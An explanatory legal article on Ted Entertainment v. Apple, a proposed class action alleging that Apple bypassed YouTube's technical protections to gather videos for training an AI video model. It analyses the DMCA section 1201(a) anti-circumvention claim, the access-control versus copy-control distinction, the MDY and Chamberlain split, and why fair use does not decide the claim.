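# The anti-circumvention claim in Ted Entertainment v. Apple: YouTube scraping, AI training and section 1201 of the DMCA

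## The lawsuit and the statute behind it

*Ted Entertainment v. Apple* is a proposed class action in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Three YouTube creators accuse Apple of getting past YouTube's technical protections to collect videos in bulk and train an AI video model on them. Their only claim is under section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that added rules on digital locks to copyright law. They do not sue for copyright infringement. On 9 October 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the section 1201(a) claim go forward without deciding whether Apple had broken the law.

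### The parties and the proposed class

Ted Entertainment, the California media company of Ethan and Hila Klein, runs the channels h3h3 Productions and H3 Podcast Highlights. Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* lists more than 5,800 videos, over 4 billion views and 2.6 million subscribers for the company. Matt Fisher posts golf videos, many of them lessons, on MrShortGame Golf, which has more than 500,000 subscribers. Golfholics, a California company, runs a golf channel of the same name with over 130,000 subscribers. The Kleins have also defended themselves in copyright disputes, and they take credit in the complaint for helping to define when a reaction video counts as fair use (the rule that some unlicensed uses of a work are not infringement).

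The link to Apple is a dataset called Panda-70M, which the creators describe as derived entirely from millions of YouTube videos. They count 508 of their videos in it, with 155 from h3h3 Productions, 283 from H3 Podcast Highlights, 62 from Golfholics and 8 from Fisher's channel. Apple's researchers disclosed that they had used the dataset in "STIV: Scalable Text and Image Conditioned Video Generation", a late 2024 study describing a model for generating video, according to 9to5Mac's *Proposed class action accuses Apple of scraping millions of YouTube videos*. Throughout the complaint, the creators call Apple's text-to-video model "Apple AI Video", which is their own label.

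That study is good evidence of what Apple's researchers trained on, but much weaker evidence of how Apple got the footage. The creators allege that Apple used automated downloading programs on virtual machines that kept changing their IP addresses to avoid detection. They plead this "on information and belief", which means they have reason to think it is true but cannot yet confirm it.

The three are suing for themselves and for a nationwide class of YouTube creators whose videos Apple allegedly scraped and trained on without permission. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs litigate for everyone in the same position, but only after a judge certifies the class by finding the members' claims similar enough to try together. Letting a claim go forward does not certify the class, which for now is only proposed. The creators put the amount at stake above $5 million.

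By the end of July 2026, Ted Entertainment had brought six separate suits based on essentially the same claim, against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026). The same three creators are also suing Snap.

### From complaint to ruling

The creators filed their complaint on 3 April 2026 (case no. 3:26-cv-02936-RS). Apple responded on 1 July with its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026), which proposed a hearing for 6 August. Federal procedure lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission within 21 days of such a motion. The creators filed an amended complaint on 14 July, which replaced the original.

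Apple moved to dismiss again on 28 July. Apple (2026) asked Seeborg to dismiss "with prejudice", which would have barred the creators from filing a third version of their complaint. Apple's lawyers argued that their first motion had already pointed out the defects and that the creators had added more jargon instead of fixing them. The lead lawyer, Dale Cendali of Kirkland & Ellis, is mainly known in AI copyright litigation for representing copyright owners. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026) notes that Cendali also leads Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS Intelligence.

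On 24 August the creators filed Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which counted eight courts that had already rejected Apple's arguments about YouTube's protections. Apple had scheduled its motion for a hearing on 1 October. MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports that Seeborg ruled on 9 October that the creators could proceed. According to Sostav.ru's *Apple предстоит суд с авторами видео на YouTube* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of the MediaPost report, he was not persuaded that the claim fails because the public can view videos on YouTube.

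### Why Congress passed the DMCA

Section 1201 of the DMCA deals with technological measures, meaning any technical means of restricting a work, such as encryption on a DVD, a password on a subscription site, or a check that a video request comes from an approved player. Court papers often call them "technological protection measures", or TPMs. The takedown notices that many YouTube users know, which make a platform remove an infringing upload, come from a different part of the act.

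Because digital copies are cheap and spread fast, Congress expected that without protection copyright owners would "hesitate to make their works readily available on the Internet". Owners could use technical measures to protect their works, but these would be of little value if anyone could lawfully circumvent them. Congress was also responding to two international copyright treaties of 1996, which required member countries to provide legal remedies against circumvention.

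Before the DMCA, someone who broke a digital lock and then made infringing copies was liable for the copies but not for breaking the lock. A Senate committee noted in 1998 that the law had never made doing so unlawful. Congress therefore had to create a new right, as both Apple and the creators agree.

The two sides disagree about what kind of control the right was meant to protect. The creators describe YouTube as the marketplace Congress wanted, where owners put work online because they can set the terms on which people see it. Apple quotes testimony that Marybeth Peters, then the head of the US Copyright Office, gave to a House subcommittee in 1997. Peters said that owners have long had the right to control access to their works, and that they may publish a work while still setting conditions on how others see it. Apple uses the passage to introduce its argument that the right covers only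 access. The passage seems at least as useful to the creators, who say they published their work on such conditions.

### The four parts of section 1201

Section 1201 sorts technological measures into two kinds. An access control governs whether or how a person can reach a work. A copy control restricts copying, or some other use, of a work that the person has already reached; Apple prefers the term "use control". The section also separates two kinds of conduct. One is the act of circumvention, such as decrypting a file to get at the film inside. The other is trafficking, which means making or supplying the tools for it. Put together, they give four combinations:

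| | Circumventing the measure | Trafficking in tools to circumvent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Access control** | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(1)(A) | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(2) |
| **Copy control** | No prohibition | Forbidden by section 1201(b)(1) |

Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a law firm's note on a record-label suit against an AI music company, describes the same scheme, in which the trafficking bans cover tools for both kinds of measure but the ban on using such tools covers only access controls.

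A dispute between the forum site Reddit and two other companies shows how the top row divides between toolmakers and users. Reddit accused SerpApi of building a tool that gets past a system called SearchGuard, and accused the AI search company Perplexity of running queries that did so. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court placed the toolmaker under section 1201(a)(2) and the alleged user under section 1201(a)(1)(A). Apple is in a similar position to Perplexity, because the creators accuse it of using downloading tools, including a program called yt-dlp, and do not claim that it made or supplied any.

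Congress left the empty cell blank deliberately. The Senate committee thought access controls needed a new ban on conduct because earlier law did not prohibit bypassing them. Copy controls did not need one, since a person who breaks one to make unlawful copies is already liable for infringement. Defendants in these cases add a second reason. Nvidia, sued by Ted Entertainment over its AI training, argued in February 2026 that the law omits a ban on bypassing copy controls so that the public can make fair use of works, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*.

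The Apple case depends almost entirely on that cell. If Apple did everything the creators allege but a court classed every one of YouTube's measures as a copy control, Apple would not have violated section 1201. The trafficking ban in section 1201(b) would not help the creators, because they do not accuse Apple of trafficking. They also have no infringement claim, so the suit would end. But if even one of the measures Apple allegedly bypassed is an access control, the same conduct can be unlawful.

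Other AI companies have made the same argument. Suno, which generates music, tried to keep record labels from adding a section 1201 claim to their suit against it. Saylor (2026), in *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, recorded the company's objection that YouTube's measure inhibits copying but does not control access, so section 1201 does not forbid bypassing it. Saylor allowed the labels to add the claim anyway.

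### What the creators must show

Section 1201(a)(1)(A) provides that "[n]o person shall circumvent a technological ..." to a copyrighted work. The statute defines two of the terms in that sentence, and under those definitions the creators must establish four things.

1. **A copyrighted work.** The videos must be works that US copyright law protects.
2. **An access control.** A technological measure must "effectively control access" to the videos. Under section 1201(a)(3)(B) it does so if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", a person has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.
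3. **Circumvention.** Apple must have descrambled a scrambled work, decrypted an encrypted one, or otherwise avoided, bypassed, removed, deactivated or impaired the measure.
4. **No authority.** Apple must have done this without the copyright owner's permission. The statute makes this part of the definition of circumvention, but it is a separate fact to prove.

Section 1203, the DMCA's provision on civil suits, also requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury from the violation.

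The creators own the videos, but YouTube builds and runs the protections. To establish the owner's authority, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs plead that a creator who uploads a video authorizes YouTube to protect it. They also plead that these protections are a large part of why many creators choose YouTube.

Under section 1201, the creators must show that Apple bypassed an access control to get their videos. They do not have to show what Apple did with the videos afterwards, and training an AI model on them would not by itself violate the section. The model does explain why Apple would want millions of videos, and it led the creators to suspect Apple.

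Apple made three arguments in its July motion, two of them against the second element. It contended that YouTube's measures restrict downloading and other uses, not access, and that members of the public do not have to do anything about those measures in the ordinary course of watching a video. Against the third element, Apple argued that by the creators' own account it either disregarded YouTube's measures or complied with them, and that neither is circumvention.

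### What a motion to dismiss tests

Apple made these arguments under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a defendant ask for dismissal because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether those facts plausibly amount to a violation. This is a low bar, but under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the judge may disregard bare legal conclusions and must find enough factual detail to make liability more than a possibility.

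The creators therefore had to describe what YouTube's measures do and how Apple got past them, not just allege that Apple "circumvented" them. Ted Entertainment pointed to allegations about descrambling tools, changing IP addresses and credentials that made Apple's software look like an ordinary viewer. Apple called the allegations conclusory and said they contained no facts about any encrypted, scrambled or otherwise locked work.

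The rule also constrained Apple. The company could not bring in an engineer to testify that YouTube's system works differently from the creators' description, or that Apple obtained its footage some other way. It had to argue that the creators would lose even if everything they described had happened. That is a hard argument to win when a legal distinction depends on technical detail, as the one between access controls and copy controls does. Seeborg had to accept the creators' account of YouTube's technology, which is one reason to be careful about reading the October ruling as a judgment on that technology.

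After a ruling like this one, the defendant ordinarily has 14 days to file an answer admitting or denying each allegation. Discovery follows, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. This is the creators' first chance to learn from Apple's own records how it obtained the videos. Apple can raise its legal arguments again at summary judgment, when the judge looks at evidence instead of allegations. It has no automatic right to appeal before the case ends. An early appeal on a disputed question of law would require permission from both Seeborg and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

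## How a circumvention claim differs from a copyright infringement claim

A copyright infringement claim concerns what someone does with a work, while a circumvention claim concerns how they gained access to it. A company that downloads a video to train a model may infringe and circumvent at once, and the owner can sue over either or both. Record companies sued Udio, an AI music generator, over both, according to the New York judge's ruling in that case, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026). The creators suing Apple allege only circumvention.

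### The two claims compared

To win on infringement, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant violated one of the owner's exclusive rights. The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the leading appeals decision on section 1201 for the western states, lists those rights as reproduction, distribution, public performance, public display and the creation of derivative works. The list does not include access, so someone who sneaks into a library and reads a book may be trespassing but has not infringed the author's copyright.

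| | Copyright infringement | Circumvention under section 1201(a)(1)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful act** | Copying the work, or exercising another exclusive right, without permission | Getting past an access control without the owner's authority |
| **Moment it is complete** | When the unlicensed copy exists | When the defendant gets past the control |
| **What the defendant must copy** | Original expression from the work | Nothing |
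| **Later use** | Can be a further infringement, and matters to fair use | Not an element |
| **Who can sue** | The owner of the right at issue | "Any person injured" by the violation |
| **Registration before suing** | Necessary for US works | Not necessary, on the prevailing view |
| **Main defences** | Permission; fair use | The owner's authority; an exemption in the statute or from the Librarian of Congress |

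Both claims need a copyrighted work, which is rarely a problem for a YouTuber, since copyright arises automatically when someone records an original video. Otherwise the claims have little in common. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a note on Hellerstein's ruling, explains what the record companies had to plead for their section 1201(a) claim against Udio to proceed. They had to plead that YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing method of scrambling the address from which a video file is fetched, is an access control, and that Udio's maker had circumvented it. Neither requirement depends on what the company copied or what it did with the music.

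Permission can defeat either claim, but an infringement defendant needs a licence to copy the work, while a circumvention defendant needs the copyright owner's authority to get past the technological measure. YouTube's terms, as the creators plead them, license other users to access videos through the service but not to use them independently of it. If that is right, the licence that lets Apple's employees watch a golf lesson on YouTube does not authorize a program to download the file some other way.

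Section 1201's exemptions have no counterpart in an infringement case. Some are in the statute. The Librarian of Congress can grant others, which lift the ban on circumventing access controls for three years at a time. These exemptions cover users of particular classes of works whose noninfringing uses the ban would harm. One lets documentary filmmakers get past the protection on a film to take short clips for criticism or comment. Ted Entertainment told Seeborg that no exemption covers downloading millions of YouTube videos for commercial use, and that Apple had not asked for one. Fair use, the main defence in AI copyright suits, works differently in a circumvention claim.

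### Registration

Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act bars a "civil action for infringement" of a US work until the owner has registered the copyright. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com*, the owner generally cannot sue until the Copyright Office has acted on the application.

A section 1201 claim is not an action for infringement. It is brought under section 1203, which does not mention registration, and trial courts have generally held that DMCA plaintiffs do not need to register their copyrights before suing. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The argument that registration is unnecessary is even stronger in California, because the Ninth Circuit treats the section 1201(a) right as separate from infringement.

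Section 1203's wording on who can sue also fits badly with a registration requirement. In the Reddit case, the toolmaker SerpApi argued that only copyright owners can bring DMCA claims. The New York court rejected this argument because section 1203 gives a claim to "any person injured", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. Reddit owns the copyright in only a small part of what its users post. It would be odd for Congress to let people who own no copyright sue but bar copyright owners who have not registered.

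The registration requirement matters a great deal for YouTubers. Record labels routinely register their recordings, but many creators in the proposed nationwide class have presumably never dealt with the Copyright Office. Ted Entertainment alone has thousands of videos. In an infringement suit, the claim over each unregistered American video would have to be dropped or delayed until the video was registered.

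### One video, followed through both claims

Suppose a company's program downloads a ten-minute golf lesson from YouTube's servers. The company trains a model on the file, and an engineer then deletes it.

1. **The program gets past the rolling cipher.** It works out the scrambled address itself, without using YouTube's own playback software (the "authorized player"). If the cipher is an access control, and the owner has not authorized this, the circumvention claim is already complete. The company has not yet infringed anything, because it has not made a copy.
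2. **The file arrives and the program saves it.** The company has now reproduced the video, which is the basic act of infringement. The circumvention claim is no stronger than it was a moment earlier.
3. **The company trains the model.** Training usually involves more copies, as software cuts the video into clips and loads them into memory. Each could be a further infringement, and the purpose of the copying becomes central to whether it was fair use. For the circumvention claim, training is only evidence of motive.
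4. **The engineer deletes the file.** This undoes neither violation. It may affect what a court can usefully order the company to do, and in an infringement case it may help the company argue that it kept no substitute for the original.

Changing one fact at a time shows what each claim depends on. If the program gets past the cipher but the connection drops before any data arrives, there may be circumvention but no copy. If the company saves the lesson but never trains on it, the golfer still has both claims. If the golfer never registered the video, they must register it before suing for infringement, but they can sue for circumvention without doing so.

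If another firm downloads the lesson from YouTube and gives it to an AI company on a hard drive, the AI company still makes copies when it trains, so it may still infringe copyright. But it has not itself bypassed any protection on YouTube, so a claim that it did would fail. This scenario matters most for Apple, and it is why the creators stress that Panda-70M, the dataset linking them to Apple, contains pointers to videos rather than the videos themselves. They say anyone who wanted to train on it had to get the footage from YouTube.

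The two claims therefore require different evidence. It is hard to train on a video without copying it, so the disclosure that Apple's researchers used Panda-70M would establish much of the factual case for an infringement plaintiff. A circumvention plaintiff still has to prove how the footage left YouTube's servers, which is a harder factual question. The creators took on that question by suing only for circumvention, but they avoided some difficult legal issues.

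### Does circumvention need a link to infringement?

The federal appeals courts disagree about how separate the two claims are. The disagreement began with a case about garage door openers. Chamberlain made the openers, and Skylink sold a remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that Skylink's remote got past a control on the copyrighted program inside the opener. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that thought the case absurd, Skylink replied that people have a right to open their own garages, even if they lose the original remote and buy a different brand.

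The Federal Circuit heard the appeal because Chamberlain had also sued over a patent, and it ruled for Skylink in 2004. It held that the DMCA "does not create a new property right for copyright owners" (quoted in Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies*, 2004). The act created new grounds for liability, and an owner suing on them must show a "reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a use that copyright law lets the owner control. A note by the law firm Jenner & Block, *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA*, points out that breaking encryption is therefore not a violation by itself, and adds that the ruling might call several earlier trial court decisions into question.

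The Federal Circuit's textual argument drew on section 1201(c), under which nothing in section 1201 affects the rights, limitations and defences that apply to infringement, including fair use. The court thought a free-standing right to control access would upset the balance that this provision preserves. It also worried that such a right would let a manufacturer put a small piece of copyrighted code in any product, protect it with a trivial lock, and use the DMCA to keep out rival parts and accessories.

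Six years later the Ninth Circuit went the other way in *MDY*, a case about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. It asked directly whether section 1201 covers circumvention when the access is not itself infringement, and held that section 1201(a) does. The Ninth Circuit said that four differences between sections 1201(a) and 1201(b) compelled this reading:

- **What each part protects.** Section 1201(b) covers measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner", which points to the traditional exclusive rights. Section 1201(a) covers measures that control access to "a work protected under this title", and does not mention those rights.
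- **The examples of circumvention.** Section 1201(a) gives descrambling and decrypting as examples. Both may let a person do no more than watch or listen, which does not necessarily infringe anything.
- **The ban on conduct.** Only section 1201(a) forbids circumvention itself, since infringement was already unlawful.
- **The exemptions.** Only section 1201(a) has the Librarian's three-year exemptions for people making noninfringing uses.

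The exemptions seem to me the hardest of the four to explain under the Federal Circuit's reading. If the ban covered only circumvention connected to infringement, people making noninfringing uses would have much less need for an exemption.

To determine the purpose of the two parts, the court relied on a Senate committee report that called them "not interchangeable" and said Congress had designed them to protect two distinct rights. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011) states the result in its title. *MDY* shows that a circumvention claim can succeed where an infringement claim fails. Players who used the program broke their contract with Blizzard, the game's publisher, but did not infringe its copyright, so MDY was not liable for helping them infringe. The court still held MDY liable under section 1201(a)(2) for trafficking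 in a tool that got past an access control.

The Copyright Office reads section 1201(a)(1) much as the Ninth Circuit does. In a 2017 report that the creators cite, it said the provision protects access controls even where the forbidden conduct would not infringe copyright. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the statute's text better than the Federal Circuit's. The Federal Circuit's concern about garage doors is legitimate, but it is much weaker when the locked work is a video that people want to watch rather than a few lines of code inside an appliance.

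Seeborg sits in the Ninth Circuit, so he must follow *MDY*, not *Chamberlain*. The creators might still be able to show the link to infringement that *Chamberlain* requires, since they say Apple got past YouTube's measures to copy whole videos. According to Loeb & Loeb, the New York court in Reddit's case declined to choose between the appeals courts and held that Reddit had shown such a link anyway. The choice between *MDY* and *Chamberlain* would matter more if Apple's copying turned out to be lawful, because a court following *Chamberlain* might then find no infringement for the circumvention to relate to.

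### Apple's use of the Ninth Circuit's rule

Under *MDY*, the creators don't have to prove infringement, but Apple also relied on the decision. It argued that section 1201(a) protects only access, so a complaint about copying does not belong there. Apple cited *Columbia Pictures v. Fung*, a 2013 Ninth Circuit decision, for the point that unauthorized downloading implicates the reproduction right. On Apple's view, a measure that stops people from downloading protects that right and therefore falls under section 1201(b), which does not forbid circumvention itself.

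Apple's lawyers listed dozens of paragraphs of the amended complaint in which, they said, the creators objected to downloading, copying, use or infringement. In one, the creators say that YouTube adopted its measures "in its effort to impede the downloading" of videos. In another, they say that Apple "profited substantially from its infringement", although they have not sued for infringement. The creators have to show an injury, and the most natural way to describe it is to say what Apple did with their videos. But the more they say about that, the more their case sounds like a copyright infringement case.

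The creators answered that it "makes no difference" whether Apple downloaded the videos or watched them after getting past the measures. They argued that Apple would be just as liable if it had defeated the rolling cipher only to stream videos outside the authorized player. They also relied on *Disney v. VidAngel*, a 2017 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that decrypted film discs and copied the films. The court said that someone who does both is liable for infringement as well as circumvention.

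That reply is a good answer to the argument about downloading and training, and Apple's own brief supports it. The brief quotes an appeals court in New York, which said that the DMCA does not address how people use material after circumvention. If later use cannot make Apple liable, it cannot excuse an earlier circumvention either. But the reply does not settle what YouTube's measures control. If they only stop people from copying videos they can already reach, Apple wins however it used the footage. The complaint's language about downloading is more damaging to the plaintiffs on that question, because it describes the measures and not just Apple's conduct.

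The circumvention claim's independence from infringement is awkward for Apple too. In a court that followed *Chamberlain*, Apple could argue that the creators must connect the circumvention to infringement, and could then contest the infringement. It cannot do that before Seeborg. Apple has also adopted *MDY*'s sharp line between access and use, which leaves it little room to argue that a lawful purpose for the videos makes the way it obtained them lawful.

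### What the creators gain and give up

Suing only under section 1201(a) lets the creators proceed without showing that their copyrights are registered or that training infringes them. It may also help them get a class certified, because the case can focus more on how YouTube's system works and what Apple's software did to it, which may be much the same for every member. In an infringement class action, the answers on registration, ownership and fair use could differ from one video to the next.

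These advantages probably explain why the creators did not claim infringement, but that is an inference. In their brief to Seeborg, they defended the circumvention claim but did not explain the omission. The Kleins have also defended their own videos as fair use, so they may not have wanted to argue for a narrow version of it, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the choice.

The main disadvantage for the plaintiffs is that they have no infringement claim to fall back on. Record labels suing over music can lose the argument about access controls and still have an infringement case. Saylor noted, for example, that the labels suing Suno were still waiting to add their circumvention claim when they asked to add more allegedly infringed recordings.

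The creators also cannot win a ruling that training on their videos was unlawful. A judgment against Apple would establish that it obtained the footage unlawfully but leave open whether a company could train on a lawfully obtained copy. Apple argues that the creators also cannot get an order to destroy the files it downloaded, because such an order would address how the files are used. The creators reply that Apple is confusing what makes it liable with what remedies a court can order.

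State law is unlikely to provide a substitute claim. Reddit included claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition in its DMCA case, but the court dismissed both, according to Loeb & Loeb. The court found that both concerned unauthorized copying, which federal copyright law governs exclusively, and that alleging circumvention did not change this. A civil conspiracy claim survived because it concerned an agreement to circumvent.

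The creators could still ask for permission to add infringement claims over any videos they have registered. Waiting is risky because copyright claims have a three-year time limit, and a final judgment in this case could prevent them from suing Apple again over the same downloads, even on a different legal theory.

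## Why fair use does not decide the claim

AI companies usually answer a copyright suit over training data by pleading fair use. None of the three arguments in Apple's July 2026 motion was a fair use defence, and on the usual reading of section 1201 such a defence would not defeat the creators' claim. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Fair use excuses infringement.
2. Section 1201(a) forbids getting past an access control, whatever the person then does with the work.
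3. A court could therefore find that training a model on the creators' videos is fair use and still hold Apple liable for how it got them.

Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, fair use is "not an infringement of copyright", but the section does not mention circumvention. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

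The second step is the rule from *MDY*, which binds Seeborg even though the Federal Circuit's *Chamberlain* decision points the other way.

The third step needs more support, because a claim that does not depend on infringement could still be subject to a fair use defence. Trespass, for example, does not require theft, but a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm still has a defence. The argument works only if the law has no similar defence for someone who bypasses an access control to make a fair use.

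### Two readings of section 1201(c)(1)

A fair use defence would most likely rest on section 1201(c)(1), which provides that nothing in section 1201 "shall affect rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*).

A defendant would stress the word "affect" and argue that a ban on access affects fair use in practice, even if the defence remains legally available, because people cannot quote, parody or analyse a work they cannot access. The Federal Circuit relied on the clause in a similar way in *Chamberlain*.

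A copyright owner would stress the words "to copyright infringement". On this reading, a circumvention claim does not change any defence to infringement. If the creators also sued Apple for copying, Apple could plead fair use against that claim, but not against the claim that it bypassed YouTube's measures.

The leading decision supporting the owner's reading is the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In 1999 he posted on its website a program called DeCSS, which decrypted DVDs so that people could copy the films. Eight studios sued him under the trafficking ban. Corley argued that section 1201(c)(1) lets people decrypt a film to make fair use of it.

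The court held that this reading was not even plausible. In its view, Congress included the clause to clarify that the DMCA covers getting past technical barriers, not what people do with the material afterwards. The clause does protect fair users, but more narrowly. A critic who unlawfully decrypts a film and then quotes ten seconds of it is liable for the decryption, but the quotation can still be fair use.

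This interpretation helps Apple as well as the creators. Even if Apple broke section 1201 to get the videos, it could still argue that the training was fair use if someone sued over it.

*Corley* has limits as a precedent here. It came from a New York court, so it does not bind Seeborg, and Corley had distributed a tool and did not claim to be making fair use of any film himself. Still, the court said that neither the trafficking bans nor the ban on circumvention could be read as narrowly as he proposed.

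The exemptions also support the owner's reading, much as they support *MDY* over *Chamberlain*, because many of the people who rely on them would have little need for them if fair use were already a defence. But the owner's reading has a real drawback, since a right to make fair use of a video is less useful to someone who has no lawful way to get the file.

### The question *MDY* left open

The Ninth Circuit has not gone as far as the Second Circuit. In *MDY*, it said that section 1201(a) does not limit fair use or other defences to infringement of the traditional exclusive rights. But in a footnote it left "open the question whether fair use might serve as an affirmative defense" to a section 1201 violation. (The defendant must prove an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff has established every element.) The company that made the game-playing program had not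 claimed fair use, so the court did not need to decide. The Federal Circuit had left the same question open in *Chamberlain*.

*MDY* therefore does not settle the point in the Ninth Circuit. Apple could plead fair use in its answer to the complaint, and Seeborg could not reject the defence simply by citing *MDY*.

A fair use defence would probably fail anyway. In another footnote, the Ninth Circuit supported its reading of section 1201(a) by citing a 1998 Copyright Office summary, which said that fair use "is not a defense to the act of gaining unauthorized access". A trial judge in Seeborg's own district rejected a similar argument in *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a trafficking case about DVD-copying software, because customers' lawful uses of their copies did not matter. The defence would also be hard to reconcile with *MDY*'s reasoning, which relied on the exemptions as Congress's way of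 balancing the owner's new right against the public's interest in access.

Even if fair use were a defence to the anti-circumvention claim, Apple would have had trouble using it to win a motion to dismiss. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit noted that the Supreme Court has called fair use "notoriously fact sensitive" and said that courts typically cannot resolve it without a trial.

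The question may have stayed open partly because it seldom comes up. In an empirical study of section 1201 litigation, Asay (2024) found that fair use appears infrequently in written opinions and the statutory exemptions almost never do.

Fair use matters more to the question of which measures are access controls. In October 2025 the AI music companies Suno and Udio filed a brief in an appeal between Yout, a site for downloading YouTube videos, and the RIAA, the trade group for American record labels. Like Nvidia, Suno and Udio argued that Congress left people free to bypass copy controls because fair use often requires making a copy (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). If a court classifies YouTube's rolling cipher as an access control, people lose that freedom for YouTube videos.

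Suno and Udio could then still argue fair use against the labels' infringement claims, so Van der Sar goes too far in writing that they would effectively lose their ability to argue it for the data they scraped from YouTube. Their practical risk is winning that argument and still owing damages under section 1201.

The brief explains well why Congress might have left copy controls out of the ban on circumvention, but it does not show that the cipher is a copy control. Congress banned bypassing access controls knowing that this would block some fair uses. A court therefore has to classify the cipher by what it does, not by which classification would be better for fair use.

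### What Congress provided instead

The DMCA's drafters heard many complaints that the act could create a "pay-per-use" society, in which people could make lawful uses of a work only on its owner's terms. An early draft had no explicit protection for fair use. After a backlash, Congress added a rulemaking on exemptions, held every three years, which a House committee called a "fail-safe".

Section 1201 also contains permanent exemptions, but none covers collecting data to train a commercial AI model. One lets a nonprofit library bypass an access control to decide whether to buy a work that it cannot otherwise examine. Others cover law enforcement, encryption research, security testing, reverse engineering to make programs work together, and stopping software from collecting personal information.

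In the rulemaking, anyone can petition for a new exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes public comments, consults a Commerce Department official and makes a recommendation to the Librarian. To show that the ban harms noninfringing uses, or is likely to, petitioners often argue that their own use would probably be fair.

Fair use matters to section 1201 mostly through the Librarian, who considers it for a whole category of users before anyone goes to court, rather than for one defendant afterwards, as a judge does in an infringement case. The D.C. Circuit has said that defences under the DMCA "deploy fair use concepts" but "do not directly incorporate" the fair use standards of copyright law.

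The exemptions have become more generous. The Librarian granted two in the first cycle, while the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). But they cover only the act of circumvention, not the trafficking bans, so an exemption that lets a professor bypass an access control does not let anyone sell the professor a tool for doing it.

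### The exemption for text and data mining

The exemption closest to AI training is for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of works. The Librarian first granted it in 2021, for films and electronically distributed books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, only researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities, and students or staff working at their direction, can use it, and only for scholarly research and teaching. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) adds that researchers must obtain their copies legally and keep the collection secure.

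Apple is a company, so it fails the first condition whatever its researchers were doing. Without that condition, Apple could point to its researchers' published study and argue that the work was partly scholarly, and the creators would reply that the study led to a commercial product.

Apple would find the other conditions no easier to meet. The creators deny that it obtained its copies legally. The exemption for films, as the Librarian adopted it in 2021, covered only those on disc or offered for digital download, so even a university researcher could not safely rely on it to copy files from YouTube's streaming service.

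The current rulemaking is unlikely to help Apple. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, it opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on 24 August. On 28 October the office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review because of opposition. The office grouped the remaining petitions into ten proposed classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027. Any exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

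The office's overview of the cycle does not mention AI training, though it identifies few of the ten classes by subject. The renewals include text and data mining, the subject of Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in the previous cycle the office refused an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. That proposal concerned people who test AI models, not companies that gather data to build them.

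A new exemption would come too late for this case anyway, because the Librarian grants exemptions for the following three years and Apple's researchers published their study in 2024.

### The First Amendment challenge

Even if section 1201 has no fair use defence, the Constitution might require one. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright law's built-in protections for free speech, and critics argue that Congress cannot avoid that protection by creating a related right that lacks it.

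In *Corley*, the Second Circuit rejected a version of this argument. It noted that the Supreme Court had never held that the Constitution requires fair use. It also thought people could still make fair use of a DVD without decrypting it, for example by filming the screen with a camcorder. The copy would be worse, but fair use had never guaranteed people their preferred copying method or format.

Recording the screen with a camcorder, as *Corley* suggested, works better for a film critic than for a data scientist. A critic needs a few seconds of footage, while training a video model takes millions of clips in a form that software can read. Under *Corley*, though, even this difficulty counts only as an inconvenience.

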